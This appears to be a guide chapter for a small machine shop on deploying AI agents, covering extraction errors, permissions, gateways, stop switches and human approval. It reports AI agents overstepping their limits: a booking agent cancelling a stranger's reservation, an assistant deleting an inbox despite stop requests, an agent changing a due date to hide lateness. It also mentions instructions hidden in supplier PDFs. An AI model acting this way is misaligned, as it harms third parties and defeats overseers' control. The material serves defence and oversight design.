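Copying details from an invoice or packing list is easier than choosing a tariff code. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CogniLife*, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract data from 52 sets of customs documents on their own platform, three times each, and report an average score of 95.8%. In the one set they describe in detail, the three runs scored between 99.0% and 99.7%, which works out to one to four wrong entries out of 389. The scoring left out another 545 entries and checked the tariff code for only one of the 44 items, so a high score doesn't mean the whole declaration was right.

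Small error rates add up, as they do on a quote form. If each entry is 99% accurate and errors are independent, only 67% of 40-entry forms would be entirely correct. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted a document as correct only if it had no errors. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 61 of 100 documents correct. The documents were deliberately difficult, so ordinary packing lists should go better. The researchers work for a company that sells one of the extraction products tested.

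Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OCR or Not?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on business documents, including delivery notes. One model recorded a quantity of 3 as 12, a number from a neighbouring row. Another error turned the part number KL-840I into KL-8401. Neither result looks wrong by itself, but software could catch both by comparing them with the purchase order.

No independent field study appears to measure how often agents book freight correctly. The nearest evidence is about how they choose carriers. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated agents for 50 shippers choosing among 20 carriers over 30 days. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to the same carrier, which couldn't carry them all. Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity reduced this concentration by a third. The simulation had no delivery failures or paperwork,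 so it didn't test whether an agent would enter the right weight or collection time.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 hotel-booking tasks. Some of the weaker models kept choosing the option at a particular position in the list, while others chose almost at random. Shuffling the options, as with suppliers' quotes, would reveal such behavior in a freight agent too.

### What one wrong lead time costs

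A small error made early in an order can carry through to shipping. Suppose the example shop's ERP system lists the anodiser's lead time as two weeks, but the anodiser now takes four. A customer wants 200 brackets in five weeks. The quoting agent allows two weeks for material and machining and two for anodising, so it promises the date with a week to spare. The order will actually take six weeks.

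The software check described for quotes calculates the earliest possible date from the same record, so it passes this promise. The scheduling agent then fills what looks like a spare week with other jobs and plans to machine the brackets in week 3. The buyer discovers the error on the Monday of week 2, when she calls to book the anodising. Without intervention, the brackets would be two weeks late. All costs in the table are illustrative.

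| Step | What happens | Extra cost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | The agent promises five weeks | $0 | $0 |
| Due date | The customer accepts, and the impossible date enters the ERP system | $0 | $0 |
| Schedule | The planner interrupts another job: three hours of extra set-up at $80 and six overtime hours at $40 extra | $480 | $480 |
| Rush purchase | A local stockist charges $350 more for the bar, and the anodiser charges $500 to finish in three weeks | $850 | $1,330 |
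| Express freight | The parts return on the last morning, so a courier takes them for $420 instead of $120 | $300 | $1,630 |
| Interrupted job | Its customer receives a 5% discount on $8,000 for late delivery | $400 | $2,030 |

The shop loses $1,230 on the brackets instead of earning the expected $800. That $2,030 difference exceeds the $2,000 at which the shop calls an error serious, although no single step comes near that amount. A limit on each purchase order wouldn't have prevented any of the losses.

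Before the quote went out, correcting the date would have taken a minute. On the Monday of week 2, someone could still have asked the customer to wait, perhaps at no cost. An agent that only buys material can't offer that option, and if it is asked to find the fastest supplier, it may well just find one. When rescuing an order requires a second exception, such as a rush fee after overtime, the software should show a person the order's total cost so far.

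### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an order passes through six steps, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.98⁶, or about 89%, so about 11 orders in 100 would contain at least one error.

Now add a check after each step. Write *q* for the chance of an error at a step, *c* for the share of errors that the check catches and *n* for the number of steps. If somebody corrects every error the check catches, the chance of an order with no remaining errors is

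(1 − *q*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

With *q* at 2% and *c* at 80%, each step leaves an uncorrected error 0.4% of the time. The chance that an order gets through all six steps without one is 0.996⁶, or about 98%, so faulty orders fall from 11 in 100 to about two.

A single final check that caught 80% of faulty orders would also leave about two faulty orders in 100. But by then the shop would have sent the quote, bought the material and perhaps paid rush fees. Early checks are worth having because they catch the error while it is still cheap to correct.

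### Why the errors are seldom independent

In the bracket job, one wrong record affected the quote, the due date and the schedule. Errors that share a cause tend to fall on the same orders, which can make faulty orders less common. If all six steps were always right or wrong together, 98% of orders would be free of errors, compared with 89% if errors were independent.

Wrong records make checks less effective. Suppose half the errors at each step come from wrong records that the check also uses. A check that catches 80% of the other errors then catches only 40% of all errors. Even if the steps are otherwise independent, the share of orders with no remaining errors falls from 98% to 93%. A second check that uses the same records will miss the errors they cause too.

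Later steps may also be unable to recover what an earlier one lost. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues examined the 158 products for which their system ranked the wrong four-digit heading first. In 35 cases the search stage had not found the right heading, so no later stage could choose it. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in manufacturing, warns of the same problem in production, where later operations depend on the physical results of earlier ones.

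When several agents work on an order, one may accept another's output without questioning it. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for government agencies in New South Wales, calls this "conformity bias" and advises those agencies to monitor messages between agents for cascading errors. The guidance doesn't measure how often this happens.

Even agents that never see each other's answers can make the same mistake. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues also ran a smaller Qwen model through their six stages, and it chose the same six-digit code as the larger one for 489 of the 632 products. The larger model matched the published code on only 406, so the two models agreed on at least 83 codes that differed from the published ones. Some of those published codes may be wrong, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that a code is correct. Using different vendors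 may not help much. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulation, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favoured the same carrier on the first day, and mixing them had no clear effect on concentration.

### Where to break the chain

At every handover, each agent should read the source record instead of relying on the previous agent's summary. The purchasing agent would take the material and quantity from the customer's accepted order, and the shipping agent would take the address from the same order. This catches copying errors and changes made since the last step, but not errors in the source itself.

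To catch a wrong lead time, the software needs a second record from a different source. The anodiser's lead time in the ERP system should roughly match how long its last few jobs took, according to the delivery notes. If the ERP system gives two weeks and the last three jobs each took four, the software should hold the quote. If there are no recent jobs, the software can still check the record's date, and the agent could ask the supplier about a lead time that nobody has confirmed for six months.

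Each number should also be passed on with its unit, drawing, revision and source. The next agent could read "300" as feet or metres, while "300 metres, drawing 4471, revision C, from the customer's order of 3 March" leaves much less room for error. Ordinary software can reject a handover if the unit is missing or the revision differs from the one on the accepted order. Because this check doesn't use a language model, the agents can't talk each other into accepting the difference.

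When two records disagree, the order should stop there, and a person should see both values and where each came from. Asking the agents to settle the disagreement, or taking a majority vote among them, could favour an error that most of them share. Resolving the stops would take the buyer 24 minutes a week if six of the shop's 60 weekly purchase orders stopped and each took four minutes. The shop can set fixed rules for small differences it has already explained, such as rounding up to a supplier's pack size, so that they don't stop the order again.

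## What the agent may read, change and undo

Checks at each handover will miss some errors, and the damage those errors do depends largely on what the agent can change. Containment means setting limits in advance, in ordinary software, so that a wrong action does little damage whether it came from a misread email, an old record or an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF. For example, the agent can be given a login that can't place an order above $500. A spending limit written only in the agent's instructions isn't containment, because the model may misread it or fail to follow it.

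### An agent that exceeded its authority

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who runs a company in Melbourne, asked an AI agent to book him into a Pilates class that often sells out. According to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian article based on BBC reporting, he was using OpenClaw, a program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird also asked whether he could move up from fourth on the waiting list for another class. The agent found that the booking system let any user cancel anyone's reservation, and it removed the person at the top of the list. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it told him, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026). Bird asked it to reverse the change, but it couldn't.

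The story rests mainly on Bird's own account, and he has since deleted his blog post about it. The details also vary. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that he took first place, which contradicts the agent's message.

Bird asked a question, and the agent responded by changing a record. The same could happen in the example shop if the planner asks whether 12 bars could be ready by Thursday. The shop has 12 in stock, but eight are reserved for another job. An agent that can edit reservations could release those eight and answer yes. If it had only read access, it could report the conflict but not change the reservations.

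The gym's website showed members a booking limit that the system underneath didn't enforce, as IBTimes UK points out. An ERP system can have the same weakness. Its order screen may reject a purchase above $5,000 while the interface that other programs use accepts it. A shop can check by using the agent's login to submit an order for $5,001 in a test copy of the system.

It can't run that test on a supplier's or carrier's website, so an agent working there shouldn't have an open web browser. The agent can instead have a few narrow tools, such as one that gets a price and one that books a collection. In a note on the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other users or outside services.

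### Logins, permissions and limits

An agent needs its own login. If it uses the buyer's, it gets every permission she has, the ERP system's log records its changes under her name, and the shop can't block the agent without blocking her too. The example shop would create four logins, one for each job. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and other cyber agencies, six in all, also recommends a distinct identity for every agent.

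Each login should have only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. The agencies give the example of a company that lets an agent write to every file so that the agent can install updates. An insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although installing updates never required that access.

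Read and write access should be separate permissions, since most office work involves reading far more data than it changes. A purchasing agent needs to read stock, jobs and prices but write only draft orders. If the ERP system offers only full access or none, the shop can give the agent a nightly export to read and a spreadsheet for its drafts.

An agent that can read strangers' emails, open customers' drawings and send messages might follow an instruction hidden in an email and send somebody a drawing. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this. A quoting agent needs to read the emails and drawings, so ordinary software should send the quote, with nothing else attached, to the address in the customer's record.

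Spending needs a limit per order and another per day. With only a $500 limit per order, an agent stuck in a loop could place 20 orders of $480 in an afternoon and commit $9,600. It could also split a $4,800 purchase into ten orders. A daily limit of $1,500 would block the fourth order in either case. The most the agent can commit before anyone looks is

daily limit × days between reviews.

That comes to $4,500 over a three-day weekend, so the shop might allow the agent to order only on working days. These sums and all the limits below are illustrative.

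The limits belong in a small program, often called a gateway, between the agent and the ERP system. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway, which checks the item, supplier, price and running total before passing it on. Only the gateway has the ERP password. The agent must not be able to edit the gateway's rules, the approved-supplier list or the log, directly or indirectly. If the limits are stored in a spreadsheet on a computer where the agent can run code, the agent can change them.

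The gateway should check every action as it happens. The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a permission that software checked only at start-up. If the buyer removes a supplier at ten o'clock, an order to that supplier at eleven should fail. A shop without a programmer will depend on its software vendor for all this, so it should ask the vendor where the limits are set and who can change them.

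The permission table shows how the example shop might set up its agents after testing has justified some unsupervised actions. Until then, every limit in the fourth column is zero.

| Job | Read | Draft | Commit below a limit | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | The request and its drawing; material, size and hours of similar past jobs | Any quote | Send a non-binding quote under $1,000 for an unchanged repeat part | Confirm an order, change the minimum margin, send out a drawing |
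| Schedule | Orders, stock, machine status | Any change, in a copy of the schedule | Move work outside the frozen window if no customer's date changes | Edit due dates or priorities, send programs to machines |
| Purchase | Stock, open orders, approved suppliers, quotes | Any order | Repeat orders of standard bar under $500 each and $1,500 a day | Add a supplier, edit bank details, release a payment |
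| Shipment | Packed orders, addresses, carriers' prices | Any booking, customs papers | Book a domestic collection under $150, up to five a day | Record an export licence decision, change a tariff code |

An action above its limit waits as a draft until a person approves it. The quoting agent can read past jobs but not their drawings, which keeps one customer's design from appearing in a message to another.

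### Sorting actions by how they can be undone

A transaction's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A $1,380 order that the supplier will cancel for a fee may do less harm than an email with the wrong attachment. The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by reversibility as well as by likelihood and impact. The costs in the table are illustrative.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Cost of undoing it |
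|---|---|---|
| Draft a quote or an order | Fully | None |
| Change the live schedule | Fully, until a machinist starts setting up | An hour of set-up after that, or $80 |
| Order 23 bars at $60 | At a cost | A 15% cancellation fee, or $207 |
| Book a carrier | At a cost | $40 if the truck has already left |
| Send a payment | Not at all, unless the recipient or the bank returns it | Up to the full sum |
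| Disclose a customer's drawing | Not at all | Perhaps the customer |

An order also becomes harder to undo as time passes. A supplier may cancel the bars free of charge on the first afternoon, charge the fee the next morning and refuse altogether after cutting them to length. The shop can give itself time to cancel without a fee by holding the agent's orders until four o'clock, when the buyer can skim the list and delete any that look wrong. A few hours' delay hardly matters for bar that takes four weeks to arrive.

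The shop should also test that it can reverse the agent's actions before it needs to. The gym agent could cancel a stranger's place but couldn't restore it. An ERP login may similarly allow an agent to close an order but not reopen it, or to delete a routing without keeping the old version. If the agent's tools can't reverse an action, someone at the shop must know how to reverse it by hand. Payments and disclosures can't be reversed, so an agent shouldn't commit them at all.

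### Placing a retried order only once

Suppose the agent orders 23 bars and the ERP system creates the order, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets an error and retries, and the shop ends up with 46 bars. If this happened to 1% of the example shop's 60 weekly orders, the shop would place about 31 duplicate orders a year, worth about $47,000 at the average order value (again illustrative).

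Programmers prevent this with an idempotency key, a reference that stays the same however many times the agent repeats a request. It works as follows:

1. When the shop runs short of a material, ordinary software creates a key from the job, the item and the line in the bill of materials.
2. The gateway saves the key and then sends the order, with the key in its reference field.
3. If another request arrives with the same key, the gateway returns the number of the existing order and creates nothing.
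4. If the gateway has the key but no order number, it searches the ERP system for the key before trying again.

The language model shouldn't create the key, because it might create a new one for each attempt. The software should hold a second request with the same key but a different quantity for a person to review. If the shop scraps some bars and needs more, the software adds a new line to the job, which produces a new key.

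An idempotency key stops the same request from being processed twice, but it doesn't stop an agent from deciding to place the same order again. In the vending simulation where Kimi K3 bought the same bundle six times, each purchase was a new decision and would have had its own key. Only a comparison with existing stock would have caught the duplicates.

### The stop switch

A stop switch has to work even when the model doesn't follow instructions. Engadget mentions an AI assistant that repeatedly deleted a Meta executive's email inbox despite several instructions to stop. Typing "stop" only adds another message to the model's input. An effective switch disables the agent's logins at the gateway, so whatever the model writes next has no effect.

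The switch should also hold any orders or emails still waiting to go out, and print a list of the agent's unfinished actions. An order might exist in the ERP system even though the supplier never received it, and the buyer would need to know. Everyone in the office should be able to use the switch without asking permission, since stopping the agent by mistake only creates some manual work. The shop can test the switch once a month by pressing it during an ordinary task and checking that the next tool call fails.

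Some stops can be automatic. The agencies suggest restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The example shop could suspend the purchasing agent after three blocked orders in an hour. The cause might be a harmless pricing change, but someone should check before the agent resumes. Suspending the agent can't recall orders that have already gone out, and dealing with those is part of incident response.

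### The boundary with the machines

An office agent does not need to control machinery. A shop can use the Purdue model, a common way of dividing industrial networks into levels, to help decide where the agent's access should end.

| Level | What it contains | In the example shop | Office agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and the parts that move | Spindle motors, coolant pumps | None |
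| 1: local controllers | Automatic control of one machine or process | The controller in each milling machine | None |
| 2: local supervision | Systems for watching and operating a machine or line | The operator's screen | None |
| 3: site-wide supervision | MES and production history | Job cards, or an MES if the shop buys one | Reads an exported copy |
| 4 and 5: business systems | Orders, accounts, email | ERP system and office computers | Reads and drafts; commits within its limits |

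In December 2025, CISA, the American cyber security agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK also took part. The agencies place language models mainly at levels 4 and 5. Lower levels more often use predictive models, for example to spot an overheating bearing. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people, equipment or the environment.

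The agencies wrote for operators of critical infrastructure, such as water treatment works. A machine shop can't cause harm on that scale, but a milling machine can injure the person next to it, and much of the advice costs a small firm little. The agencies recommend pushing data out of the machine network instead of giving AI a permanent connection into it. For example, an MES could write a file of finished operations every 15 minutes for the scheduling agent to read, so anyone who took control of the agent would have no path back to the machines.

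A shop can leave such a path open by accident. If its milling machines load their programs from a shared folder on the office network, an agent that can write to that folder can change how a machine moves, even without a login at level 1 or 2. Cutting speeds in a routing carry the same risk if software copies them into machine programs. A person should release both the programs and the cutting speeds.

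*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite arrangement, in which agents run the machines. Its simulated factory, modelled on a real demonstration line, had six stations around a conveyor belt and put wooden blocks on plates. The agents ran on Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough for a single workstation. Before each call to the model, ordinary software removed every physically impossible action from the model's list of tools, such as inspecting a plate that wasn't yet in the inspection station.

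The researchers compared a single agent in charge of everything, six agents that messaged one another, and a coordinator that directed six others. Each arrangement attempted each of nine tasks ten times. All three completed every run of the five basic tasks, which included refilling an empty magazine and reworking a defective product. With two orders at once, they completed 29 of 30 runs.

The other three tasks contained faults that no machine reported, and success ranged from 20% to 100%. When one station held only defective blocks, the single agent switched to another station in all ten runs. The coordinator switched in only two, and in the other eight it kept sending work between assembly and inspection until time ran out. When a section of the conveyor failed, the coordinator found a way around it in all ten runs, and the single agent did so in four. Across all nine tasks, the coordinator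 completed 87% of runs and each of the others completed 93%.

The experiment gives a shop no reason to set aside the agencies' advice. The agents' success depended heavily on which fault occurred, and safety decisions are most likely to arise when a fault is unexpected. The experiment also measured finished orders in a simulation, where nobody could get hurt. It is still impressive that the agents diagnosed these faults at all without instructions for handling them, and a larger model might do better. Köhle and colleagues themselves suggest instead that the agents write a production program and test it in simulation, and that an engineer approve it before it runs on real machines.

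Office systems can also fail without reporting an error. An ERP system might mark an order as sent even though the email to the supplier bounced. After each commit, the gateway should read the record back and check that the message went out, instead of relying on the initial success response.

### Whether agents should do only low-risk work

The May 2026 guidance groups the risks of agents into five classes. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the machine shop.

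| Risk class | What goes wrong | In the example shop |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | The purchasing agent can edit bank details |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure | A scheduling add-on keeps access that nobody reviewed |
| Behaviour | An agent reaches its goal in an unintended way, or somebody manipulates it | The agent "fixes" a late job by changing its due date |
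| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread a failure | A wrong lead time passes from the quote to the schedule |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | All four agents share one login |

An owner could fairly object that the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks rules out most of what makes an agent worth buying. Almost everything in a machine shop's office, including quotes and purchase orders, involves money, customers or confidential drawings. Bill Simpson-Young, who heads the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety research body, told SecurityBrief Australia that the way forward "isn't about avoiding this technology" but about deploying it responsibly.

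An agent that only drafts orders can still save much of the buyer's time. If she needs ten minutes to prepare an order and three to check an agent's draft, drafting cuts her work on 60 orders a week from ten hours to three. Letting the agent send every order unchecked would save at most another three hours, worth $120 if her time costs $40 an hour. One additional $2,000 mistake every 16 weeks would cancel out that saving. These figures are illustrative, and drafts would save less in a shop where checking an order takes nearly as long as preparing it.

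Limiting what an agent can do can also make a task low-risk. Purchasing is dangerous if an agent can buy anything from anyone, but the agent can't lose much if it can only reorder standard bar from an approved supplier, for up to $500. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners allow for this approach. They recommend deploying agents in phases, with gradually increasing access, and evaluating them continuously to decide when to extend or withdraw their autonomy. They also recommend controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself.

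The objection is strongest where speed matters. A customer who asks for a price on Friday evening may have chosen another shop by Monday if the quote is still an unsent draft. For repeat parts, the agent could send a quote that doesn't bind the shop until somebody confirms the order. For a new part, the owner has to weigh the risk of losing the job against the risk of quoting a wrong price. Models read complex drawings poorly, so waiting will often be cheaper.

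### Customers' drawings and outside models

Most commercial agents run on a model in another company's data centre. When a quoting agent reads a drawing, it sends a copy there before drafting anything, so spending limits and approval of the finished quote cannot prevent the disclosure.

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by outside parties. They highlight engineering information such as schematics, which stays valuable to an attacker for years, and warn that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders. Their advice concerns the operator's own plant data, but most of the drawings in a machine shop belong to customers, so the shop may not have the right to share them.

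The shop should first read its confidentiality agreement with each customer. If the agreement forbids disclosure to third parties without consent, sending a drawing to a model's provider may breach it even if no person there opens the file. The shop can ask the customer for consent, and will then need to know from the vendor where it processes drawings, how long it keeps them, who can see them and whether it trains models on them. The shop should have those answers written into its contract with the vendor. Employees' free chatbot accounts may have quite different terms, so the shop needs a rule for them too.

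Export-controlled drawings need stricter treatment, because sending technical data can be an export. Under American rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled data can count as an export, even inside the United States. European Union rules cover sending controlled technology electronically to a destination outside the EU. The American rules exempt, under certain conditions, unclassified data that stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient. But a model can't work on an encrypted drawing, so a shop shouldn't assume that the exemption covers an AI service. Removing the customer's name doesn't help, since the controlled information is usually in the design.

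A workable default is that no agent can open a drawing until a named person has marked it as allowed. But a quoting agent that watches the inbox may read an attachment before anyone has classified it, so ordinary software should sort incoming mail first. It can pass on messages from customers whose work the shop has cleared and hold all others, including the text of the email, which may describe the part in detail. If the example shop held five messages a week and each took two minutes to classify, the work would take ten minutes a week.

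For restricted work, the shop can work without the agent or run a model on its own computer. Köhle and colleagues ran theirs on one workstation with a single graphics card, so this is technically possible, though they didn't test it on drawings. A local model avoids sending the file to a model provider, but the shop still has to control which employees can open the file, where backups are stored and whether a support technician can log in from abroad.

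## Where a person must approve, and when approval works

A shop has to decide where to set an agent's limits, which determine which of its actions wait as drafts for approval. Each approval takes a few minutes away from someone's other work, and it prevents a loss only if the draft is wrong and the reviewer notices. A short formula compares that time with the losses approval prevents.

### When a review is worth its cost

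Write *p* for the chance that a draft contains an error, *d* for the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* for the loss if it goes out and *c* for the cost of the review. Over many drafts, reviewing saves an average of *p* × *d* × *L* per draft, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 2% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and each review costs $5 (seven and a half minutes at $40 an hour). Review saves money if an uncaught error would cost more than $5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about $357. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, the threshold rises to about $833. All figures here and for the example shop below are illustrative.

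The loss from an error often differs from the value of the transaction. A mistaken order may cost only the supplier's cancellation fee, while a missing $40 bag of inserts can hold up an $8,000 job. The formula also leaves out the delay a review causes and the errors reviewers introduce into correct drafts, so a review that barely saves money by the formula probably isn't worth doing.

| Draft | *p* | *d* | *L* | Average saving | Cost of review | Does review pay? |
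|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote for a new part | 5% | 50% | $2,000 | $50.00 | $5 | Yes |
| Small non-binding quote for an unchanged repeat part | 1% | 70% | $200 | $1.40 | $2 | No |
| Schedule change that moves a customer's date | 5% | 60% | $400 | $12.00 | $2 | Yes |
| Schedule change outside the frozen window that moves no customer's date | 3% | 50% | $80 | $1.20 | $2 | No |
| Material order for one job | 2% | 70% | $800 | $11.20 | $2 | Yes |
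| Small repeat order of standard bar | 2% | 70% | $75 | $1.05 | $2 | No |
| Express freight | 5% | 70% | $300 | $10.50 | $2 | Yes |
| Cheap domestic collection | 2% | 50% | $100 | $1.00 | $2 | No |

The example shop would eventually let its agents commit the actions marked "No" without a person's approval. But the answers depend on *p*, which the shop doesn't know when it installs an agent. If 5% of the standard bar orders were wrong instead of 2%, the average saving would be $2.63 and review would be worthwhile. A person should therefore review all of a new agent's drafts at first, and the corrections will give the shop its first estimate of *p*.

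Automatic checks lower *p*, because fewer wrong drafts reach the reviewer. They probably also lower *d*, because the errors they remove tend to be the obvious ones. A shop should estimate both numbers again after adding a check.

### Cases that need a person whatever the sum

The formula uses averages, which are of little use when a possible loss is very large or hard to price. A person should approve anything that involves safety, the law or a customer's specification, and any new supplier or bank account. For example, a lifting bracket made from the wrong alloy could injure somebody, and ordering many other bars correctly would not make up for the injury.

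The agent's past error rate is also misleading for new suppliers and bank accounts. An agent may handle 98% of ordinary supplier emails correctly, but an email announcing new bank details is far more likely than most to be fraudulent.

Specifications often change informally. A customer might write that "the usual aluminium is fine" when the drawing names a particular grade, and the reviewer has to know which document to follow. Wegner, in slides for a talk on engineering software for defence work, ranks federal law first, followed by regulations, customer orders, programme guidance and shop-floor practice. An engineer must accept each change before it enters the approved requirements, and the log records the sources, the decision, the approver and the time. A machine shop could give its reviewers the same ranking. If the drawing specifies 6082 and the shop normally uses 6061, the shop follows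 the drawing until the customer agrees otherwise in writing.

The Australian Government's technical standard for AI agents requires the government's own agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent acts by itself over several steps. It also lists human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions as one way to maintain oversight. In a firm of 45 people, the accountable person should be a named employee, because responsibility for a wrong order can't rest with the office as a whole.

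### Who approves what

The example shop could divide the approvals like this:

| Draft | Approver | Deputy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote for a new part | Estimator | Owner | Formula |
| Price below the minimum margin | Owner | None; the quote waits | Formula |
| Order confirmation to a customer | Estimator | Owner | Formula |
| Changed material, tolerance or revision | Estimator, once the customer agrees in writing | Quality inspector | Always |
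| Schedule change that moves a customer's date or breaks the frozen window | Planner | Foreman | Formula |
| Material for one job, or any order above the agent's limit | Buyer | Planner | Formula |
| New supplier | Buyer | Owner | Always |
| New bank account | Bookkeeper, after calling the supplier | Owner | Always |
| Parts that fail inspection, and quality certificates | Quality inspector | A second qualified inspector | Always |
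| Export licence decision or new tariff code | Dispatch manager with export training | Owner, with outside advice | Always |
| Express freight, or a collection above the agent's limit | Dispatch manager | Buyer | Formula |

Ordering and paying must stay separate when a deputy steps in. The planner is a safer choice than the bookkeeper to cover for the buyer, because the bookkeeper would then approve orders and also release the payments for them.

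Panchal, who works for a software vendor, proposed a similar division in the trade magazine *American Machinist* in November 2026. Agents collect the details of a request, find similar jobs, draft quotes, suggest schedule changes and prepare quality paperwork. A person approves prices and commitments to customers, and whoever runs the floor approves production priorities. Qualified staff accept finished parts, sign them off and decide what to do with those that fail inspection.

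Panchal decides what needs a person's approval by the kind of decision, while the formula uses the expected loss. Small repeat quotes would therefore need approval under Panchal's rule but not under the formula. Panchal's rule is probably the better starting point because it needs no estimate of *p* or *d* and is easy to explain to staff. It takes more staff time as volume grows, because a $300 repeat quote needs the same approval as an $8,000 quote for a new part. It also covers only quoting, scheduling and quality, so a shop has to work out its own rules for purchasing and shipping, where a single mistaken approval can send money to a criminal or goods to the wrong country.

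A vendor has an interest in telling owners that they will stay in control. Having agents draft and people approve is a cautious division of work, but it protects the shop only if those people find the errors.

### How often reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security audits, summarises earlier research that distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the buyer approves 300 metres of bar for a job that needs 300 feet. In an error of omission, the person misses something the machine didn't flag, such as threaded inserts that the agent left off the order.

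People using an automated aid can miss many of the problems it fails to flag. The blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems when the aid gave no warning, while people working without it missed 3%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

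Experts seem less prone to automation bias when doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. Three studies with similar conditions did find it, but their evidence was much weaker.

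Experts still sometimes accept wrong advice from AI, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

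#### Approval over time

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rates are low partly because many reviews leave comments without approving or requesting changes. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall.

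Part of this rise may be justified, because the agents received updates during the seven months and their code may have improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. The trend also varied, with 52% of people approving more often over time and 28% less often.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to measuring *d*. Claude Code is an agent that writes software, and by default it used to ask users before running each command. Users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test reviewers directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command.

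Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI filter blocked 89% of the same commands. With *p* at 2% and *c* at $5, lowering *d* to 13.6% would raise the minimum loss at which review pays for itself from $357 to about $1,840. Lowering *d* to 5% would raise it to $5,000.

Those figures are probably too pessimistic for a machine shop's office. The testers were working in an artificial environment, so a dangerous command could not harm anything of their own. Anthropic was also explaining why it decided to replace the requests with its filter, and it benefits when customers let its agent run longer.

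Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users supervise Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed as they gain experience. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

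### How far coding agents resemble office agents

A buyer approving purchase orders is in a similar position to a programmer approving commands. Most drafts are right, the request arrives in the middle of other work, and approval takes one click. But she sees perhaps 12 orders a day, so she would seldom reach the fiftieth request in one sitting. She also knows the suppliers and must deal with the consequences of a wrong order herself.

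Other differences make office work riskier. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but the only way to test a quote is to send it. Anthropic notes that supervision may develop differently where checking an agent's work takes the same expertise as doing it, which is often true of estimating. It also found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible, but its example of such an action is emailing a customer, which is the last step of a quoting agent's main task.

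Business agents often stop for human input sooner than coding agents do. The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* reports on a survey of 306 practitioners, in which finance and banking was the most common field. About 68% of the agents in live use took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five.

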